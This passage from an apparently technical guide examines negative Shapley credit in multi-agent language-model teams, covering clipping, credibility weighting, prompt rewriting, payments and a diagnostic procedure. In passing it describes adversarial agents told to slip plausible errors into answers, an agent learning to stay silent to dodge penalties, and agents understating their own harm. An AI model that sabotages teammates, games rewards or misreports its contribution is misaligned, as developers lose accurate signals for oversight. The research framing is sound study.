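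With this signed credit, a model with 1.5 billion parameters completed 96.9% of unseen household tasks, compared with 86.9% for the baseline method, GiGPO. The gain reflects positive and negative credits together, so the effect of the penalties alone is unclear. In a sample of training runs on household tasks, only 2.6% of the steps with any credit had negative credit. A further penalty for broken subgoals did not help on mathematics problems, where the average score was 57.1% with it and 58.2% without it.

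The same study tested a simpler method that assigned credit by locating the first error, without using the dependencies between subgoals. It scored 3.2 points higher than GiGPO on household tasks but 42 points lower on an online shopping benchmark, and its success rate on question answering was zero. Yang and colleagues would instead use the first error to build preference pairs, but these results are a reason to test that approach on several kinds of task.

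*Semifactual Credit-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2026) compares positive and negative adjustments to the credit of individual tokens. The method rewords a problem without changing the answer, measures how much the model's prediction of each token shifts, and adjusts the token's credit according to how stable the prediction was. Using only the negative adjustments gave the best average accuracy on five sets of competition mathematics problems, ahead of using only the positive ones or both.

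The two studies penalize different things. In the second study, a negative adjustment marks a token as unstable, not necessarily harmful, and changes the credit of a model that still learns from its correct answers. Neither study includes an agent that can avoid a penalty by leaving the work to its teammates, so neither shows whether signed credit would improve a team or make its members too cautious.

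## Choosing what to do with a negative credit

Training an agent on its signed credit is only one way to respond when that credit is negative. The best response depends on whether the developer can train the agent, whether the team needs the agent's role, and how the team combines its agents' work.

| Response | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Train on the signed credit | The developer can train the agent, and its behavior varies between attempts | The agent learns to stay silent |
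| Set negative credits to zero | The developer is dividing payments and cannot charge anyone | Harmful work costs no more than doing nothing |
| Give the agent less weight | Several agents answer the same question | A poor judge lowers the wrong agent's weight |
| Rewrite its prompt | The agent's instructions are unclear or incomplete | The new prompt misses the real cause |
| Replace its model | The team needs the role, but this model fills it badly | The new model works badly with the other agents |
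| Remove it | The full team does at least as well without it | The team loses an agent that it needs on rare tasks |

### Setting negative credits to zero

Clipping negative credits at zero breaks credit conservation. In the running example, the clipped credits add up to 0.7, although the team scored only 0.4. Multiplying them by 0.4/0.7 restores the total but moves the penalty to the other agents.

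| Agent | Signed credit | Clipped at zero | Clipped and rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Database | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Reviewer | −0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

Without the Reviewer, the Planner and the Database agent would get 0.5 each. After clipping and rescaling they get 0.2 each, so they bear the whole 0.6 loss that the Reviewer caused.

Training rewards don't have to add up to the team's score, but clipping causes a different problem there. In an earlier example, a Reviewer's edits earned +0.3 on 40% of tasks and −0.3 on the rest. With signed credit, editing every draft earns −0.06 on average, and editing only the drafts that need it earns 0.12. With clipped credit, both earn 0.12, so the Reviewer has no reason to become selective. (SHARP's planner credit has a similar weakness, because it counts workers' negative credits as zero.)

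Clipping also turns estimation errors into rewards. If an agent's true credit is zero and its estimates have a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the clipped estimates average about 0.04. A developer who has to clip payments should therefore average the credits over many tasks first.

### Clipping large credits

Another kind of clipping limits credits or message rewards to between −1 and 1. This preserves their relative proportions only if no value lies outside the limits. Yang and colleagues state that it does preserve them, which is true for the team scores between 0 and 1 in their framework. If an evaluator grades out of 10 instead, the credits in the running example become 3.5, 3.5 and −3, and clipping turns them into 1, 1 and −1, reducing the total from 4 to 1. Credits of −1.5 and −9 would both become −1, so agents that did very different amounts of harm would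 get the same penalty.

Dividing every credit by the maximum score, here 10, keeps the credits in proportion. The developer should use the same divisor for every run. Rescaling each run separately, as Yang and colleagues suggest, keeps the proportions only within each run, so a credit of −0.03 in one run could become as large a penalty as −0.3 in another.

### Reducing an agent's weight

If several agents answer the same question, the developer can keep a harmful agent but give its answer less weight. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh, 2025) gives all agents the same initial credibility score. For each question, a coordinator model reads the agents' answers and credibility scores, then writes the final answer. A judge grades this answer from −1 to 1, and each agent's credibility rises or falls according to the grade and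 the agent's contribution.

The main experiments used teams of five small language models, three of which were instructed to slip plausible errors into their answers. The agents either exchanged messages over six randomly chosen links or formed a chain ordered by credibility. The table shows accuracy in percent, first when the coordinator did not receive the credibility scores and then when it did.

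| Model and arrangement | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MMLU (mathematics and statistics) | MATH (harder mathematics) | Research questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, random links | 39.5 → 47.5 | 20.5 → 35.5 | 33.0 → 40.0 | 1.0 → 52.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, chain | 23.0 → 43.0 | 28.0 → 44.0 | 17.0 → 32.0 | 64.0 → 84.0 |
| Mistral 7B, random links | 6.0 → 12.0 | 12.0 → 21.0 | 6.0 → 11.5 | 72.0 → 86.0 |
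| Mistral 7B, chain | 2.0 → 13.0 | 26.0 → 32.0 | 2.0 → 8.0 | 84.0 → 77.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, random links | 65.0 → 75.5 | 17.5 → 43.0 | 65.0 with scores (no comparison listed) | 42.0 → 59.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, chain | 50.0 → 60.0 | 42.0 → 52.0 | 50.8 → 59.8 | 85.0 → 90.0 |

Credibility scores raised accuracy in 22 of the 23 comparisons. Majority voting, which needs no judge, still did better on GSM8K. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this to mistakes in judging what each agent contributed to a mathematical argument.

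The method depends heavily on the judge, which in these runs was GPT-4o mini, a stronger model than the agents. With Llama 3.2 3B as the judge, Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K fell by 54%. The weaker judge sometimes returned only two contribution scores for a team of five. GPT-4o mini also graded programs poorly, often giving full marks to code that did not work. On 50 programming tasks, the teams with credibility scores solved 12% or 16%, depending on the arrangement, while a single agent solved 32% before any discussion.

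The experiments provide little evidence about Shapley credit, because a judge estimated the contributions in every run in the table. When agents talk to each other, Shapley values require a new conversation for each coalition, which Ebrahimi and colleagues considered impractical. They used Shapley values only when the agents answered independently, and reported accuracy for one model, Llama 3.2 3B. In that setting, the share of fully correct answers rose by 3.6 percentage points on GSM8K, 5.75 on MATH and 2 on MMLU. They conclude that the judge's estimates closely approximate Shapley values, but they base this on similar credibility curves in different set-ups and did not compare the two measures on the same runs.

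A coordinator can also become a target. Lee, Yun and colleagues argue in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* that adversaries can manipulate systems that rely on a leader. They propose a leaderless protocol in which agents repeatedly filter and refine answers.

### The double-sign error

After each question, Ebrahimi and colleagues update an agent's credibility as follows:

new credibility = old credibility × (1 + η × contribution × reward)

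Here η is a learning rate, which Ebrahimi and colleagues set to 0.1, and the reward is the judge's grade. The formula makes sense if the contribution measures only how much influence an agent had, because the reward then shows whether that influence was good or bad. But a Shapley value already has a sign. If a harmful agent has a negative contribution and the team fails, the reward is also negative, so their product is positive and the agent gains credibility.

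Suppose a team earns a reward of 1 if it consists of the Planner, the Database agent or both, but any team with the Reviewer gets −1. The empty team gets 0. The credits are then 1/3 for the Planner, 1/3 for the Database agent and −5/3 for the Reviewer, which add up to the full team's reward of −1. All three agents start with a credibility of 0.5.

| Agent | Credit | Credibility using credit × reward | Credibility using credit alone |
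|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.33 | 0.483 | 0.517 |
| Database | 0.33 | 0.483 | 0.517 |
| Reviewer | −1.67 | 0.583 | 0.417 |

With the formula applied directly to the credits, the agent that caused the failure becomes the most credible member of the team.

The paper also requires the contributions to add up to 1. This could prevent the error, depending on how the developer rescales them. Dividing the credits by their sum of −1 gives −0.33, −0.33 and 1.67. Multiplying these by the reward of −1 brings back the original credits, so the update is correct. Setting the negative credit to zero before rescaling would give the Planner and the Database agent 0.5 each, so they would take the whole penalty for the failure. Ebrahimi and colleagues don't specify how they rescaled the Shapley values, but the accuracy gains in those runs suggest that the error either did not occur or did limited damage.

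The double sign does not arise in the runs with a judge, because the judge is instructed to score contributions between 0 and 1. However, an agent can then lose credibility in a failed round even if it argued for the right answer.

The published examples also imply a step missing from the formula. In one failed round, the credibility scores of two agents with a contribution of 0 rose from 0.484 to 0.494 and from 0.361 to 0.369, although the formula would leave them unchanged. These increases are consistent with rescaling all five scores to keep their total constant. As a result, agents that contribute little to a failure gain credibility. Rescaling does not fix a double sign, because it multiplies every score by the same positive number.

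A developer with signed credits can simply leave the reward out of the formula:

new credibility = old credibility × (1 + η × credit)

At a rate of 0.1, an agent with a credit of −0.3 loses 3% of its credibility per question, and half of it after about 23 questions.

Weights are less useful in a pipeline. The Reviewer in the running example edits the team's only draft, so there is no other answer to weight more heavily. The developer could instead let the Reviewer suggest edits that the Planner can reject.

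### Rewriting the prompt

An agent may do harm because of its instructions, and changing those requires no training. *HiveMind* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) automates these changes for a team of agents that trades stocks. Three analyst agents study news, prices and company accounts. Three more turn these analyses into optimistic, pessimistic and neutral outlooks, and a trader agent makes the trading decision.

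Every five trading days, the system computes each agent's Shapley credit. A coalition's score is its Sharpe ratio, which is its return above the risk-free rate divided by the volatility of its returns. If the lowest credit is below a threshold, a language model reviews that agent's successes and failures and adds lessons to its prompt. The credit does not have to be negative, so the selected agent is the weakest but not necessarily harmful.

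The table shows returns over two three-month periods.

| Stock | Fixed prompts, late 2024 | Rewritten prompts, late 2024 | Fixed prompts, early 2025 | Rewritten prompts, early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 27.08% | 27.59% | 2.45% | 3.89% |
| Meta | 4.44% | 13.72% | 6.88% | 15.15% |
| Microsoft | 6.15% | 7.95% | 8.29% | 12.62% |
| Nvidia | 14.76% | 22.60% | −41.71% | −21.81% |

Rewriting the prompt helped in all eight cases and beat buying and holding the stock in seven. But four technology stocks over six months are a small sample, and their prices tend to move together. Xia and colleagues also did not compare their method with rewriting the prompt of a randomly chosen agent, so the gains may come from the added lessons, regardless of which agent receives them.

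The method cuts the number of model calls for one set of credits by 83.7%, from 448 to 73. It gives a score of zero to any coalition without a trader or without a working path from an analyst to the trader, which leaves 49 of the 128 coalitions to run. It also reuses an agent's output whenever the inputs are the same, so the three analysts run once each. Each of the three outlook agents runs once for each of the seven possible groups of analysts, which takes 21 calls, and the trader runs once for each of the 49 remaining coalitions.

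Scoring teams without a trader as zero can give the trader most of the credit or blame for a week's result. Suppose all 49 working teams have a Sharpe ratio of −1 in a bad week, whichever analysts and outlook agents take part. The trader's credit is then about −0.64, while each of the other agents gets about −0.06. In a good week with a ratio of 1, the signs reverse and the trader has the highest credit. The system would therefore tend to rewrite the trader's prompt after losses and leave it alone after gains, even if the trader's decisions were equally good. Replacing the absent trader with a simple trading rule would make the comparison more informative.

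### Payments between self-interested agents

In the examples so far, the developer decides what happens to a harmful agent. If agents belong to different owners or pursue their own rewards, they can negotiate payments instead. *Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system in which each agent considers whether its planned action would help or harm the others. The agent offers compensation if the action would do harm and asks for payment if it would help. After the task, the agents estimate their contributions and negotiate the final shares.

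In one test, one agent loses 1 by pulling a lever, which lets another open a door and gain 10. Without a payment, the first agent has no reason to pull the lever. Each agent's Shapley credit is 4.5, half of their joint gain of 9, so the agent at the door should pay the other 5.5.

By the same logic, a negative credit is a debt. In the running example, the Reviewer would pay 0.3 into a common fund. Together with the 0.4 the team earned, this covers the 0.7 due to the Planner and the Database agent, so nobody has to clip or rescale the credits. But the Reviewer needs money to pay, and it would be better off refusing if it can. An agent that assesses its own harm also has a reason to understate it.

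Hua and colleagues did not test a case like the Reviewer's. In their other two experiments, a fighting game and a simulated software company, the final agreements gave every agent a positive share. In the game, these shares came within 2.9 percentage points of the expected ones, or within 6.3 points when agents used only the reasoning before each action.

The formula for the final shares also contains an error. It uses an agent's contribution to the full team in place of its contribution to each coalition. Because the Shapley weights add up to 1, the result is leave-one-out credit. In the lever example, if each agent alone scores 0, each would get 9, although there is only 9 to divide. Negotiation may correct this, but a developer should not use the formula as printed.

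### Replacing or removing the agent

An agent can be worth replacing even if the team needs it. In the earlier comparison of stand-ins, the Database agent had a credit of −0.1 relative to a stronger reference model. Replacing it with that model would raise the team's score from 0.7 to 0.8, but removing it would lower the score to 0. A developer should therefore test replacement and removal separately in the full team.

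Removing the agent is the better choice if the team does at least as well without it and no available replacement would improve the team's performance further. Removal also saves the cost of running the agent. If the agent helps with some kinds of task and harms others, the developer can call it only for the tasks where it helps.

### A procedure

1. **Confirm the sign.** Check that the credit's whole confidence interval lies below zero. Have a person grade some of the answers, in case the grader is biased against the agent's style.
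2. **Test removal in the full team.** Run the team with and without the agent on the same new tasks, because a negative credit may come only from smaller teams.
3. **Look for duplicates.** If other agents have the same model and instructions, remove them together as well. Otherwise one blocker can hide the effect of removing another.
4. **Read the messages.** Start with the tasks where removing the agent made the most difference. To test a suspicious message, remove or replace it and rerun what follows. The cost of doing this for every message grows with the number of messages and the length of the run, as Zhang notes in the survey of orchestration traces, so test only a few.
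5. **Act.** Make one change at a time, starting with one that is easy to reverse. If the Reviewer replaces correct figures, for example, first let it comment on drafts without editing them. If that fails, train it, replace it or remove it.
6. **Measure again.** Compare the old and new versions on tasks that played no part in the diagnosis. The agent with the lowest measured credit was probably also unlucky, so its next credit would tend to be higher even without a change. Recompute the other agents' credits too, because a change to one agent can alter them.

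The following table can help with the diagnosis.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The credit is negative, but removing the agent lowers the score | The agent does harm only in smaller teams | Compare the coalition scores and keep the agent if the team is fixed |
| The credit is positive, but removing the agent raises the score | The agent is useful alone but not alongside the others | Repeat the removal test on new tasks |
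| The team fails, but removing any one agent changes nothing | Duplicate blockers, or several separate faults | Remove similar agents together, then try other pairs |
| Every credit is zero in a failed run | No coalition can succeed with silent stand-ins | Use capable stand-ins or search for the first error |
| The agent that submits the answer has a high credit despite its mistakes | Its stand-in submits nothing | Use a stand-in that passes the draft on unchanged |
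| The sign changes when the developer repeats the measurement | Too few runs or tasks | Add tasks and recompute the interval |
| The credit is negative, but the agent's answers look correct | A biased grader | Have people grade answers from teams with and without the agent |
| Payments add up to more than the outcome | Clipping at zero | Compare them with the signed credits |
| Many credits are exactly 1 or −1 | Clipping on a scale that is too large | Divide by the maximum score instead |
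| A harmful agent gains credibility after failures | A double sign | Update credibility with the signed credit alone |
| The agent stops contributing during training | Silence earns more than trying | Test whether the full team did better when the agent spoke |
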